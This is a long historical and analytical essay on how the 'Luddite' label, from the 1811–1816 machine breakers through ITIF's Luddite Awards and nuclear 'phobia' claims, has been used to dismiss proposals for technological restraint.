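# How the Luddite label has shaped debates over technological restraint

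## The Luddites and how their name became a general insult

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of Ned Ludd, a leader who almost certainly never existed. Today their name means someone who dislikes new technology. The Conversation's *What's a Luddite?* describes a mild use and a harsh one: people call themselves Luddites when they cannot find the emojis on a phone, and they call others Luddites for ignorantly refusing something new. The harsh use also appears in politics. For more than sixty years, opponents have applied the Luddite label to people who proposed to slow, limit or forgo a technology, calling them hostile to technology itself.

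Such people propose technological restraint, meaning a decision to delay, limit or forgo developing or using a technology that could be built. The mildest form is delay. In 1833 the printer of The Dublin Penny Journal, a cheap weekly, kept four men at two hand presses, often day and night, because he did not want to set an example by buying a printing machine that would put men out of work. A moratorium halts an activity for a fixed time or until some condition is met. One example is New York's proposed pause on new data centers, which moved closer to becoming law in June 2026, according to NPR's *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026). Limits on use allow a technology under certain conditions. Britain's engineering union sought a condition of this kind in 1956, when it demanded that employers consult unions before introducing automation.

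A ban forbids a technology. Parliament banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth, in 1552 and repealed the law in 1809, shortly before the Luddites appeared. Relinquishment, the furthest-reaching form of restraint, means giving up the development of technologies judged too dangerous, with no planned end. The computer scientist Bill Joy used the word this way in 2000, referring to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Machine breaking, the deliberate destruction of machinery by workers in a dispute, differs from all of these, but people use the Luddite label for them all.

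### The events of 1811 to 1816

The disturbances began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 among framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames. They attacked the wide frames that employers used to make cheap, inferior goods. In 1812 the movement spread to the West Riding of Yorkshire, where croppers, the skilled men who trimmed the nap from finished cloth, attacked shearing frames and gig mills. It also spread to Lancashire, where weavers attacked steam-powered looms. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* traces machine breaking in England back to the second half of the seventeenth century, and finds the Luddite outbreak unusual for its intensity and regional character.

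The Luddites were also unusual for their letters. A proclamation of 23 December 1811, now in the National Archives, threatens death "by order of King Lud" to anyone who informs on frame breakers to the Nottingham authorities. A week earlier *The Times* had reported the case of John Ingham, a workman accused of sending a lace manufacturer a threatening letter from "Ned Lud and Co." Ned Lud was supposed to be a Leicestershire apprentice who had once smashed his frame with a hammer. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told NPR that in the version a Nottingham newspaper printed in 1811, Ludd's master had been expecting too much of him. The version in which Ludd broke frames because he was insane first appeared in 1847, according to the etymological entry on Quword, so the madness seems to be a later addition.

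The government sent some 12,000 troops and introduced a bill to make breaking a stocking frame a capital crime. The existing penalty was up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. The House of Lords debated the bill on 27 February 1812, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, and Lord Byron, the poet, gave his first speech there that day. He argued that poverty had driven honest men to the attacks, which he did not defend, and that Parliament should hold an inquiry before it passed a "death-bill". He also argued that men who would not inform on their neighbours when the penalty was transportation would hardly do so when it was hanging. He ended by saying that convicting a starving weaver under such a law would take "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" and a hanging judge. Two days earlier, in a letter reproduced in King's Collections' *Britannia*, he had told an ally,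 Lord Holland, that Holland might think him too lenient and "half a frame-breaker myself". Opponents of the bill tried to adjourn the debate and lost by 32 votes to 17. The bill became law on 20 March.

No judge appears to have passed a death sentence under the new act. The courts could rely on older laws, such as one from 1782 that made breaking the tools of the woollen trade a capital offence. By the time of the largest trials, the charges went well beyond frame-breaking. In April 1812 about 150 men with hammers and axes attacked Rawfolds Mill near Huddersfield, and the defenders shot two of them dead. On 28 April a group of croppers ambushed and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner.

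A special court sat at York in January 1813. Three men were hanged for Horsfall's murder, and Executed Today's *1813* records fourteen more executions on 16 January. The BBC's *Are you a Luddite?* reports that another 25 men were transported from York, and that at Lancaster eight were hanged and 38 sentenced to transportation. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, when a band smashed lace machines at Loughborough. Historians have since changed their minds about what the Luddites wanted and how much of it they got.

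### Deluded, misguided, ignorant

In 1813 "Luddite" still meant a member of one particular movement, so nobody could use it to dismiss opponents of machinery in general. Critics instead accused such opponents of error, a form of abuse older than the Luddites. *Machinery hurtful to commonalty* (2015), an essay on the history of the idea, credits the Lancashire magistrate Dorning Rasbotham with first portraying machine breakers as technological illiterates, in a 1780 tract on cotton machinery.

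The Lords debate shows how widely people shared this view. The Lord Chancellor, speaking for the bill, said that the outrages began in a "mistaken notion" that improved machinery hurt the workers, when in fact it helped them. The Earl of Lauderdale, who wanted an inquiry first, agreed with him on that point. Lord Holland, another opponent of the bill, spoke of the "deluded multitude". Byron came closest to dissent, remarking ironically that the rejected workmen "in the blindness of their ignorance" had failed to rejoice at improvements so beneficial to mankind. Even he allowed that in better times the new frames might have helped masters without harming men. The two sides disagreed about hanging and the causes of the distress, but much less about whether the rioters had misunderstood machines.

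Opening the proceedings at York on 4 January 1813, the judge Alexander Thomson told the grand jury that "evil designing persons" had probably planted the idea that machinery reduces the demand for labour. In his charge, which Yorkshire On This Day's *Alexander Thomson, Baron of the Exchequer, fires the Georgian state's opening salvo* reprints, he argued that lowering the cost of a thing increases its consumption at home and abroad, and so keeps up the demand for people to make it. If England gave up its machines, he said, other countries would take them and undersell English goods, and the trade would die. He told the jury that a "more fallacious and unfounded argument" than the workers' could not be made, and later called them "deluded persons".

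Two days later, James Alan Park, prosecuting Horsfall's killers, called the machine breakers "misguided people" and their reasoning a fallacy that nobody who understood the subject would seriously maintain. Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013) quotes him saying he raised this less for the jury than for the large crowd in the courtroom. The economics had no bearing on who shot Horsfall, but Park used the murder trial to teach a lesson about machinery that he presented as settled knowledge.

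David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the day, had believed that labour-saving machinery benefited every class, but he retracted this in 1821 in a chapter added to the third edition of his main work, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter gives the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes each year on wages. His workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 of profit. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500 while the others produce goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But once he has taken his usual £2,000 out of the goods, only £5,500 is left to pay wages. His demand for labour has fallen by more than half, though his profit is unchanged.

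Ricardo argued that a country's net income (profits and rents) can hold steady or rise while its gross output, which supports workers, falls. He therefore concluded that the labouring class's opinion of machinery "is not founded on prejudice and error" but agrees with correct economics. Thomson and Park had told the courtroom nearly the opposite eight years earlier.

Ricardo did not recommend restraint. He thought that in practice machines are introduced gradually, and that the extra profit becomes savings that eventually employ people again. He also argued, much as Thomson did, that a state could never safely discourage machinery, because capital would go abroad and take all of its demand for labour with it. So Ricardo held both that the workers could be right about their own interests and that holding machines back would be a mistake. The York speeches had treated these two questions as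 one. Other economists were more reluctant to concede that machinery could hurt workers. Nassau Senior, lecturing in 1830, maintained that it could not lower the general rate of wages, "except in two cases". His *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* credits Ricardo with the first, in which labour goes into building machines when it would otherwise have made goods for workers. In the second, the machine itself uses up more of such goods than it produces.

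Very little of this reached popular writing. In 1830, farm labourers in southern England broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots. The publisher Charles Knight responded with a penny pamphlet on destroying machinery for the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge, which produced cheap books for working people. The pamphlet reportedly sold 10,000 copies in a few days and 120,000 later, though History of Information's *Charles Knight Promotes the Advantages of Technology to Agricultural Workers* gives these figures as uncertain. A longer book, *The Results of Machinery*, followed in 1831. Knight told his readers that the difference between workers who objected to machines and workers who accepted them was "a want of knowledge".

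Knight's main example was the book his readers were holding. One printer could do the work of two hundred copyists, so at first the press put 199 of them out of work. Then a thousand printed books sold for every handwritten one, and papermakers, typefounders and binders found new jobs. A copy of *The Results of Machinery* cost a shilling, while a handwritten copy would have cost two pounds. By 1845 Knight had sold 50,000 copies. In the preface to a new edition, he recalled the riots as "a blind rage", as quoted in History of Information's *In Response to the Swing Riots Charles Knight Explains How Mechanized Printing*. Knight admitted that the copyists lost their living, but his example offers nothing to workers who expect to lose theirs.

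The *Dublin Penny Journal* made this objection to Knight's book by name in January 1833. The article began by insisting that nobody capable of a moment's reflection could be prejudiced against machinery, much as twentieth-century critics of technology would later begin. It then denied that workers opposed machinery out of ignorance. The Irish labourers who crossed to Liverpool by steamer for half a crown, it said, would laugh at the idea of going back to sail. Workers understood the benefits, but they also knew that a new machine might leave them destitute in a country with little other work and no poor law. "Society" might help a displaced workman in England, the article argued, but hardly in Ireland. It therefore held an employer who brought in a machine merely to enrich himself morally responsible for the poverty that followed.

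### How the word widened

The name was not originally an insult. Binfield thinks it was either what the machine breakers called themselves or a term of praise among them, which the authorities then took over. *Luddite* (2025), an entry on the word-history site Wordorigins, traces "Ned Lud" to *The Times* of 16 December 1811, "Luddites" to the same paper on 30 January 1812, and "Luddism" to the *Hull Packet* of 15 September 1812. The *Oxford English Dictionary* dates "Luddite" slightly earlier, to 1811. For more than a century afterwards, people used the word infrequently, and to refer to the events of the 1810s.

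"Luddite" became a general insult long after the Luddites were first portrayed as ignorant. For most of the nineteenth century, people who wanted to belittle an objection to machinery did so without using the name. This complicates the account of Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites and calls himself a Luddite. He told NPR that prosecutors tied Luddism to backward-looking attitudes "from day one", which is right, and that elites and business interests very quickly found the terminology useful.

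In the earliest general use of "Luddite" in the Wordorigins entry, the writer denies having a Luddite attitude. George Sokolsky's column in the *Houston Chronicle* of 15 February 1947 attacked David Lilienthal, the nominee to head the new US Atomic Energy Commission. Sokolsky wrote, "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", then asked for more regard for its social consequences. That October, under the headline "King Ludd: 1947 Model", the *Washington Post* compared the Luddites to James Petrillo, the musicians' union leader who was fighting phonographs and juke boxes. The *Post* still felt it had to remind readers who the Luddites were.

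Dictionaries date the change later. Quword's entry says the word has been applied to people who reject automation and technology "from at least 1961", and the BBC reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first example is from *New Scientist* in 1970. These are only the earliest examples found, so the 1947 column supersedes both. The same Wordorigins entry reports that the word became 300 times more frequent between 1960 and 2000 in Google Ngram, which counts words in scanned books. It warns that the data are full of errors and that only the direction of the trend is reliable. The multiple is also large partly because the word was so rare to begin with. Still, the timing suggests that the 1947 examples were early uses and that the word became popular after 1960.

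The word spread partly through disputes over automation. In April 1956 the Amalgamated Engineering Union voted to demand consultation on automation, a joint committee of unions, employers and government to oversee the change, and pay for displaced workers until they found other jobs. Some newspapers reported the vote as a Communist victory, but The Spectator's *Automation* (1956) described the demands as almost as close to Liberal policy and noted that they were widely accepted in the United States. A few days later, a Mr Owen assured the Minister of Labour in the House of Commons that trade unionists no longer confined themselves to "the philosophy of the Luddite movement" and welcomed new techniques (Hansard, 1956). He then asked for early consultation. Nobody in the exchange had called the unions Luddites, so Owen was evidently anticipating the charge. The 1961 date for a sense of the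 word tied to automation is consistent with the insult already circulating in such disputes.

C. P. Snow, a scientist turned novelist, applied the word to people who had broken no machines and had no wages at stake. In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, he complained that literary and scientific people no longer understood each other. Apart from the scientists, he said, Western intellectuals had never tried, wanted or been able to understand the industrial revolution. The passage, which a later edition prints under the title *Intellectuals as natural Luddites* (2012), continues: "Intellectuals, in particular literary intellectuals, are natural Luddites." Snow was using the word to describe a temperament, and in that sense it could be applied to anybody, whatever they were proposing.

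Twenty-five years later, the novelist Thomas Pynchon (1984), in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, called Snow's use of the word "clearly polemical", intended to suggest an irrational fear and hatred of science. He thought it was also politically convenient, because it let a speaker call opponents both reactionary and anti-capitalist. By then, he wrote, people applied the word with contempt to anyone with doubts about technology, "especially the nuclear kind".

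Economists also use the name in the term "Luddite fallacy", the belief that labour-saving technology causes lasting unemployment across the whole economy. The standard reply is that machines lower costs and therefore prices, so people buy more of the product or spend what they save on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. According to Economics Help's *The Luddite Fallacy*, economists almost universally agree that new technology does not raise long-run unemployment, though it may raise unemployment temporarily. Thomson made the same argument in 1813 and also used the word "fallacy".

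The phrase is a fair name for a claim about total employment in the long run. It doesn't fit the fears of a worker who expects to lose a particular trade, or Ricardo's case, in which wages fall first and recover only as savings build up. More recent economists have also paid more attention to how unevenly the gains from automation are shared. People tend to ignore these distinctions in ordinary argument. David Friedberg, a technology investor and White House adviser, said on a podcast in 2026 that the idea of AI destroying jobs "is a Luddite idea" and is proven wrong every day.

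Some free-market writers objected to the use of "Luddite" as an insult. The Cato Institute's *Does more technology create unemployment*, from the 1980s, observes that conservative economic thinkers tend to disparage people who fear technology as Luddites. It calls this unfair to someone like Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics who worried about automation, because the real Luddites were "uneducated working people". The paper defends Leontief against the label but does not challenge the York portrayal of the Luddites.

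By the end of the 1980s, people were using the insult with little reference to machines. A Commons motion from the 1989–90 session, in the records of the UK Parliament, blamed Margaret Thatcher for a £30 billion shortfall in manufacturing investment and described hers as "Britain's first Luddite government". Later targets listed by the BBC include the rock band Oasis and opponents of identity cards, planning reform and the supermarket chain Tesco.

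### The neo-Luddites of the 1990s

A few critics of technology took the name for themselves. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in the American magazine *Utne Reader*. Her neo-Luddites were activists, workers, neighbours and scholars who questioned the belief that unbridled technology means progress. She wanted people to ask, before adopting a technology, whose interests it served and how it would affect communities and the natural world. She went further, calling for the dismantling of genetic engineering and of nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies, and for a search for new technologies on a local scale.

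Kirkpatrick Sale, the other figure usually named as a founder of neo-Luddism, published *Rebels Against the Future* in 1995, a history of the Luddites that drew lessons for the computer age. In April 1996 he and others held a "Second Luddite Congress" at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio. Its manifesto rejected violence and described "a leaderless movement of passive resistance to consumerism" and to the technologies of the computer age. The media critic Neil Postman is also usually listed as a neo-Luddite, though he did not consider himself a Luddite.

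The congress in Barnesville was badly timed, opening ten days after the FBI arrested Ted Kaczynski on 3 April 1996. Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the press called the Unabomber, had mailed or planted home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995 that killed three people and injured 23. His long manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, published in 1995, opens by calling the industrial revolution and its consequences "a disaster for the human race". Sale continued to insist that neo-Luddites did not want to hurt anyone or destroy property. The BBC's retrospective on the word, for the 200th anniversary of the Rawfolds attack, named only Kaczynski in its account of the neo-Luddite movement.

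## What calling someone a Luddite does in an argument

A word that covers both a union's request for consultation and a bomber's manifesto conveys little about any particular proposal. People who use it against a call for restraint rely on a longer argument, which they usually leave unstated. Written out, it runs:

1. A person proposes not to build or use some technology until a condition holds.
2. So that person opposes technology.
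3. Opponents of technology have been wrong before.
4. So we can dismiss the proposal.

Calling someone a Luddite for proposing to restrain a technology treats the proposal as opposition to technology in general, ignoring which technology it covers and under what condition. Someone who wants a new drug kept off the market until its trials are complete does not oppose medicine. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* asks whether supporters of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, or of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, are "all mere Luddites". Both treaties restrain particular technologies, and a person can support either without holding any view of technology in general.

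The inference is sounder when nobody could meet the condition. A person who would allow a technology only after someone had proved it harmless in every respect is in effect asking for a ban. If the same person sets that condition for every new technology, "opposes technology" is a fair description. So a critic has to check whether the condition could be met before applying the label.

People who say that opponents of technology have been wrong before usually point to jobs. World Traders' *2018 Tacitus Lecture* (2018) calls the menace of innovation an idea that "has never once proved correct", and cites nineteenth-century Nottinghamshire, the "Silicon Valley" of its day. But a county can prosper while its framework knitters are ruined, and Ricardo showed that a machine could cut the wage fund while profits held steady. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in ACM Ubiquity, accepts that mechanisation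 eventually raised British living standards, but thinks it far from clear that typical workers gained in the early stages. He says that those who had worked to acquire valuable skills were often hurt most.

Even if every warning that machines would destroy jobs had been wrong, that would be weak evidence about ozone or nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet*, an essay from a Washington think tank, responds to scientists' warnings about thinking machines with the remark "This kind of fear is not new", then cites a 1920 play in which robots take over the world and a 1964 warning to President Johnson about automation. But a play is not a forecast, and the age of a fear doesn't show that it is false. Someone looking back can also easily count a warning as a false alarm when the harm never arrived because governments acted, which is the outcome the Montreal Protocol's supporters hoped for.

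If past opponents of new technologies were usually wrong, that is a reason to think the next warning is probably wrong too. But whether to dismiss a proposal for restraint also depends on how bad the harm would be and what would be lost by waiting, and their record doesn't show either.

### Winner's account

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (MIT Technology Review, 1997) that the label keeps sceptics out of policy debate. He heard people apologise for even the most tepid criticism with "I'm no Luddite, but…". Critics in his country were so anxious to affirm technological progress that press reports of a growing neo-Luddite movement astonished him.

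The people who had taken the name, or had it forced on them, included Chellis Glendinning, Kirkpatrick Sale and the novelist and philosopher Wendell Berry. According to Winner, they believed that simple tools often work better than the complex ones that replace them. They considered renewable energy better than oil and coal, and organic farming better than chemical farming, and they thought local economies last longer than ones built for global trade. They wanted justice, ecological harmony and personal dignity to guide technical change, rather than efficiency and profit, and they thought the speed of digital life was unsuited to a balanced life.

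Critics such as Berry and the filmmaker Godfrey Reggio hold opinions about which technologies are good. Berry wrote in loving detail about the implements of traditional farming, and Reggio used state-of-the-art cinematography to attack the global production system. Winner wrote that only "zealots for technologies of a different brand" would call such people anti-technology.

He argued that the label has a political effect. Calling dissenters romantic, unrealistic or negative "effectively excludes them from policy debates", so ill-considered change can go ahead unopposed. His example was President Clinton's National Information Infrastructure Advisory Council, which had considered how to computerise the nation's schools. Nearly all the panelists, he wrote, were known enthusiasts, and reports of their deliberations stressed how unanimous they were. Neither Neil Postman of New York University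 nor Larry Cuban of Stanford, both prominent sceptics, was invited.

Other evidence also suggests that the council was one-sided. *The Computer Delusion*, Todd Oppenheimer's July 1997 article in the *Atlantic Monthly*, reported that two thirds of the council's 36 members worked in the high-tech and entertainment industries. When Oppenheimer asked members about the possible downsides of computers in schools, they told him they had not discussed them. The programme was estimated to cost $40 billion to $100 billion over five years. In its report on schools, the council also declined to compare computers with other uses of the money, such as smaller classes.

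Bracey (1998), a council member, disputed this picture in *Teachers and Technology*, complaining that Oppenheimer had wrongly dismissed the council as uniformly pro-technology and recalling "no consensus on everything". The National Information Infrastructure Advisory Council had also announced that it would ask whether putting every school online by 2000 was an appropriate goal and would make a real difference. This is close to the question Winner thought nobody had raised, although the council could put it on the agenda without inviting anyone who would answer no.

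On either account, Winner's example does not show that the label kept anyone off the council. He cites nobody who passed over Postman or Cuban because of a reputation for Luddism. Postman did have that reputation. In *Of Luddites, Learning, and Life* (1993), he guessed that his role in an education journal was to be its "resident Luddite". But the council's purpose explains his absence just as well. According to *United States Advisory Council on the National Information Infrastructure*, an outline of the order that created the council, the Secretary of Commerce would choose members to bring private-sector advice to a government task force, which was to propose policies to "accelerate deployment" of the network. Government Executive's *Blueprint For the Information Superhighway* (1996) also describes the council's task as devising a strategy for promoting the network. An official choosing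 members for such a body would look for promoters even if the Luddite label did not exist.

The sceptics also had a public platform. Cuban (1997) made his case in *High-Tech Schools and Low-Tech Teaching*, published in *Education Week*, the main newspaper for American schools. The Christian Science Monitor interviewed Postman in *'Why Do We Need the Computers?'* and called him one of the nation's most articulate education critics. In *Class Wars*, the Wall Street Journal even gave one side of a debate on the subject to Theodore Roszak, who had subtitled his book "A Neo-Luddite Treatise". In 2000 Cuban and others backed a call for a moratorium on buying computers for elementary schools. The call made national headlines, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keyboards Vs. Creativity* (2000).

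Known sceptics had access to the press but no seat on the council, which supports Winner's complaint about how the administration chose its advisers. To support his claim about the label, he would have needed someone who chose the council's members to cite the label as a reason for excluding sceptics, or an experiment on how hearing the word "Luddite" affects people's judgement of a proposal.

### The Luddite Awards

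The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes policies to speed up innovation, turned the label into an annual prize. ITIF (2015) named ten nominees for 2014, and the public voted to give the first award to the states that had blocked Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. The losing nominees included the National Rifle Association, for opposing smart guns, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for opposing health IT.

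In December 2015 ITIF announced ten more nominees, as the year's most egregious cases of "stymieing the progress of technological innovation". They had sought quite different things:

| What the nominee sought | Nominees for 2015 |
|---|---|
| A ban | Campaigners against "killer robots"; the Center for Food Safety, over engineered salmon; Wyoming, over "citizen science" |
| A limit on use | States restricting licence plate readers; California's governor, over radio tags in driving licences; the Federal Communications Commission, over broadband; Ohio and others, over red-light cameras |
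| Protection of an existing trade | Governments favouring taxi drivers over car-sharing; the paper industry, over electronic labels |
| A warning, with no ban | "Alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" |

The bans were narrow. The Center for Food Safety had sued to stop one fast-growing salmon that American regulators had approved, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Center for Food Safety's opposition to GE salmon earns it 'Luddite Award'* (2016), and it also campaigned for labels on engineered food. Wyoming's law hardly concerned new technology. Route Fifty's *Did These States Help Stifle Innovation in 2015?* (2015) traces it to a lawsuit between ranchers and an environmental group that had found *E. coli* in streams at 200 times the legal limit. The state responded by making it a crime for the public to collect such data, even on public land.

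The limits on use were mostly about privacy or fairness. Vermont restricted how long police could keep plate-reader data. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have let drivers choose a licence with a radio tag, though new American passports had carried such tags since 2006. Ohio required an officer to witness any violation that a camera caught. The FCC, the communications regulator, had adopted net neutrality rules, which require broadband companies to treat all traffic alike. Eggerton's *ITIF Nominates FCC as Innovation Killer* quotes ITIF's complaint that these rules would "freeze network innovation". But Route Fifty reports that ITIF recommended replacing Vermont's time limit with audits to check that police used the data properly. Vermont and ITIF both wanted a safeguard but disagreed about which one to adopt, and calling one side Luddite hides how much they agreed.

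The two nominees protecting a trade most resemble the textile workers of 1811. The paper and envelope makers' associations had organised a group, Consumers for Paper Options, to address the shift from paper to internet-only information. It campaigned against a federal plan to replace printed drug information with electronic versions. In Print & Promo Marketing's *Consumers for Paper Options Urges FDA to Rescind Switch to Electronic Drug*, the group says it does not want to hinder "the natural evolution of technology". The group clearly has a commercial motive, but Gaffney (2015), in *FDA's Electronic Drug Labeling Proposal Comes Under Fire*, reported that patient safety groups and legislators with no paper to sell raised the same objection, that the plan could put patients at risk.

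The AI "alarmists," who asked for less than any other nominee, came first in a month-long public vote with 27 percent, ITIF reported. Its president, Robert Atkinson, then said of the two most famous, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology and added that hardly anyone invested as much as Musk in advancing AI. He faulted them for frightening the public and so giving "aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society.

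This concession removes the second step of the argument, since Atkinson no longer claims that the people he is criticising oppose technology. His remaining claim, that talk of doomsday will scare off money for AI research, can be argued on evidence. ITIF did give reasons, writing in its report, as quoted by Gizmodo, that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that this "should not be debatable". Yet members of a panel ITIF had held earlier in 2015 put superhuman machines anywhere from 5 to 150 years off. On funding, Russell and Tegmark (2015) replied in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* that AI was attracting more investment than ever.

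ITIF mostly explained its opponents' views by their motives. Atkinson said the awards showed how "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" can stifle progress. The 2014 report, quoted in Loeb's *Warding Off General Ludd*, traces all ideological Luddism to a "general longing for a simpler life from the past". ITIF (2016) described AI's critics as driven by "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance". None of these explanations allows for a critic who has studied a technology, found a danger in it, and may be right.

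ITIF has also used the label alongside an argument. Miller and Atkinson (2013) called the belief that robots were taking American jobs a "neo-Luddite" narrative, but they examined the economic literature and explained where they thought the analysis had gone wrong, so their case against the belief does not depend on the label.

The awards' influence is hard to judge. ACM Ubiquity, which called them a dishonest way of curtailing debate, also said in 2016 that they had attracted little attention. It compared them to the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire used from 1975 to 1988 to mock wasteful government spending, often on research. Ed Catmull, a founder of the film studio Pixar, thought the Golden Fleece Awards had made people afraid to take risks. If that is right, ITIF had adopted a method that once discouraged the innovation it wanted to defend. The AI award, at least,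 was remembered long enough for Fortune (2023) to cite it as an irony.

### The case for using the label

The label's defenders have a better argument than the label usually conveys, which is that many alarms are false and that delay also does harm. Even ACM Ubiquity grants that some warnings about engineered organisms, electromagnetic fields and vaccination are unsubstantiated or "just bogus". *Revenge of the Luddites* (Atkinson and Ezell, 2013) argues that incomes grow more slowly and medical progress suffers where a society deliberately limits innovation. A patient who dies before a delayed treatment arrives is as much a victim as one killed by a rushed treatment, but is much harder to identify.

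Some opponents reject whole technologies. Glendinning's manifesto called for dismantling genetic engineering, and Atkinson and Ezell describe French protesters who uprooted engineered grapevines at a national research institute. No safety test would have satisfied Glendinning or the protesters. A busy legislator who keeps hearing such objections might reasonably want a rule of thumb for judging them.

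The rule would be a base-rate argument, one that judges a new case by how often similar cases have turned out true. Let *p* be the share of alarms that prove true, *H* the harm if a true alarm is ignored, and *D* the loss from delay. Assume for now that delay prevents the harm entirely. Going ahead then has an expected loss of *p* × *H*, so delay is worthwhile only when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. The figures below are invented.

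| Case | True alarms (*p*) | Harm (*H*) | Cost of delay (*D*) | Expected loss (*p* × *H*) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 200 | 1 | 4 | Delay |
| Smaller harm | 2% | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | Go ahead |
| Costlier delay | 2% | 200 | 10 | 4 | Go ahead |
| Fewer true alarms | 0.2% | 200 | 1 | 0.4 | Go ahead |

In the starting case, 98 of every 100 alarms are false, yet heeding all 100 leads to a loss of 100 units, while ignoring them leads to a loss of 400. The two losses are equal when the share of true alarms is *D* divided by *H*, or one in 200. A long list of mistaken alarms therefore doesn't settle by itself whether to heed alarms. But the defenders are right that delay can be the worse choice, as it is in the other three cases after ordinary changes to the figures. Delay is also worse if it prevents little of the harm. If waiting prevented only a fifth of the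 expected loss of 4 units per alarm, it would avoid a loss of 0.8 but cause a loss of 1. This is one reason the condition in a proposal matters so much, because a moratorium during which nobody learns or fixes anything may only postpone the damage.

Estimating *p* is hard because it depends on which warnings are counted. It will be low for warnings about total employment and may be much higher for warnings about toxic chemicals. The historical record can't help with the largest harms, such as human extinction, because no one would survive to record that a warning was correct. Defenders of the label can fairly answer that this uncertainty also weakens the case for restraint. If the imagined harm is a million units, a one in 100,000 chance of it is enough to outweigh a delay that does one unit of harm, so anyone could block any technology by describing a large enough catastrophe. The calculation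 needs some evidence about the particular danger, because otherwise it will support whatever conclusion the person doing it already favored.

Such evidence can change the answer in either direction. Suppose independent reviewers examine 1,000 alarms, of which 20 are true, and endorse 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. They will endorse 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so an endorsed alarm has about a 14 percent chance of being true. With the smaller harm of 20, the expected loss rises from 0.4 to 2.8, and delay becomes the better choice. A rejected alarm has about a 0.45 percent chance of being true. With the original harm of 200, the expected loss falls from 4 to 0.9, and going ahead becomes the better choice. Dismissing or heeding every alarm because 2 percent are true gets one of these cases wrong.

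Knowing who raised the alarm is a good substitute for a review in one situation, when that person objects to every new technology. The objection then carries no information, because the person would have made it whether or not the danger was real. Calling that person a Luddite is rude, but the point is sound. Even so, it leaves the chance of danger at 2 percent, where it stood before the person spoke, and that was enough to justify delay in the starting case. Atkinson also cannot make this point against Musk or Hawking, since he has agreed that neither is a Luddite.

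## Nuclear power: objections treated as irrational fear

Opponents of nuclear power often faced accusations of irrational fear. Like the Luddite label, these accusations can make it seem unnecessary to ask whether an objection is right.

The word "Luddite" itself seems to have been rare in this dispute. *Luddites Past and Present* (Donnelly, 1986) collected uses from the previous dozen years, including those by the British prime minister about the car industry in 1975, an American science magazine about opponents of genetic engineering in 1983, and a Toronto newspaper about the miners' leader Arthur Scargill in 1984. Its only example on nuclear power is a remark, drawn from the historian David Noble, that people had applied the label to lawyers representing opponents of new plants. Donnelly names no official, executive or scientist who did so. Pynchon complained that people used the word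 against doubts of "the nuclear kind" but gave no example either.

Some defenders of nuclear power accused its opponents of hostility to technology without calling them Luddites. Samuel McCracken's 1982 book *The War Against the Atom* attacked the antinuclear movement. Kirkus Reviews summarises his view of the activists as "far from being simple Luddites", since they liked electronic, amplified music. But The Wilson Quarterly's *Background Books* (1985) reports that he also called nuclear power their "perfect demon", because attacking it let them attack large corporations, the government and technology at once. *Nuclear power in crisis*, written during Jimmy Carter's presidency, similarly describes the opponents as educated people attacking the technology they had benefited from.

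### The phobia diagnosis

In 1961, an American Medical Association magazine described fear of atomic energy as a phobia, "nucleomitophobia", according to Real Time 1960s' *Fear of Nuclear Radioactivity Increasing in U.S* (1961). Its examples were people who saw submarines in Lake Michigan firing mysterious rays at the shore, and who were not proposing any policy. By the mid-1970s, psychiatrists were studying the political dispute itself, as Pahner (1976) did in *A Psychological Perspective of the Nuclear Energy Controversy* for a project partly run by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

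Robert DuPont, an American psychiatrist who treated phobias, did the most to publicise the diagnosis. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he recalled that a journalist had asked him to watch 13 hours of television news about nuclear power from an 11-year period. He noticed that the stories were mostly about things that might happen or had almost happened. He called this "what if" fear, and between about 1980 and 1985 he visited plants and wrote and spoke about it. In November 1984 the US Energy Department agreed to pay him $85,000 to see whether the fear could be overcome, according to *Nuclear fear a phobia* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press.

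DuPont thought people feared nuclear power because they imagined an accident that would kill many at once, did not control the plant, were unfamiliar with it, and thought they could do without it. He considered unfamiliarity the most important reason. He treated people who were afraid of lifts by having them ride in lifts, and he thought reactors should stand in the middle of big cities, where everyone would get used to them.

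He was right that fear is a poor guide to danger. He told Press that more Americans feared nuclear plants than feared cigarettes, which kill vastly more people. But a fear is only a phobia if it is out of proportion to the danger, so the diagnosis depends on how dangerous reactors are, and the two sides disagreed about that. Two of his four reasons are also ordinary political opinions, since a calm person can think that a utility shouldn't be trusted with a reactor or that the country doesn't need another one. And "what if" describes any precautionary proposal, meaning one that calls for restraint before the feared harm has been shown to occur.

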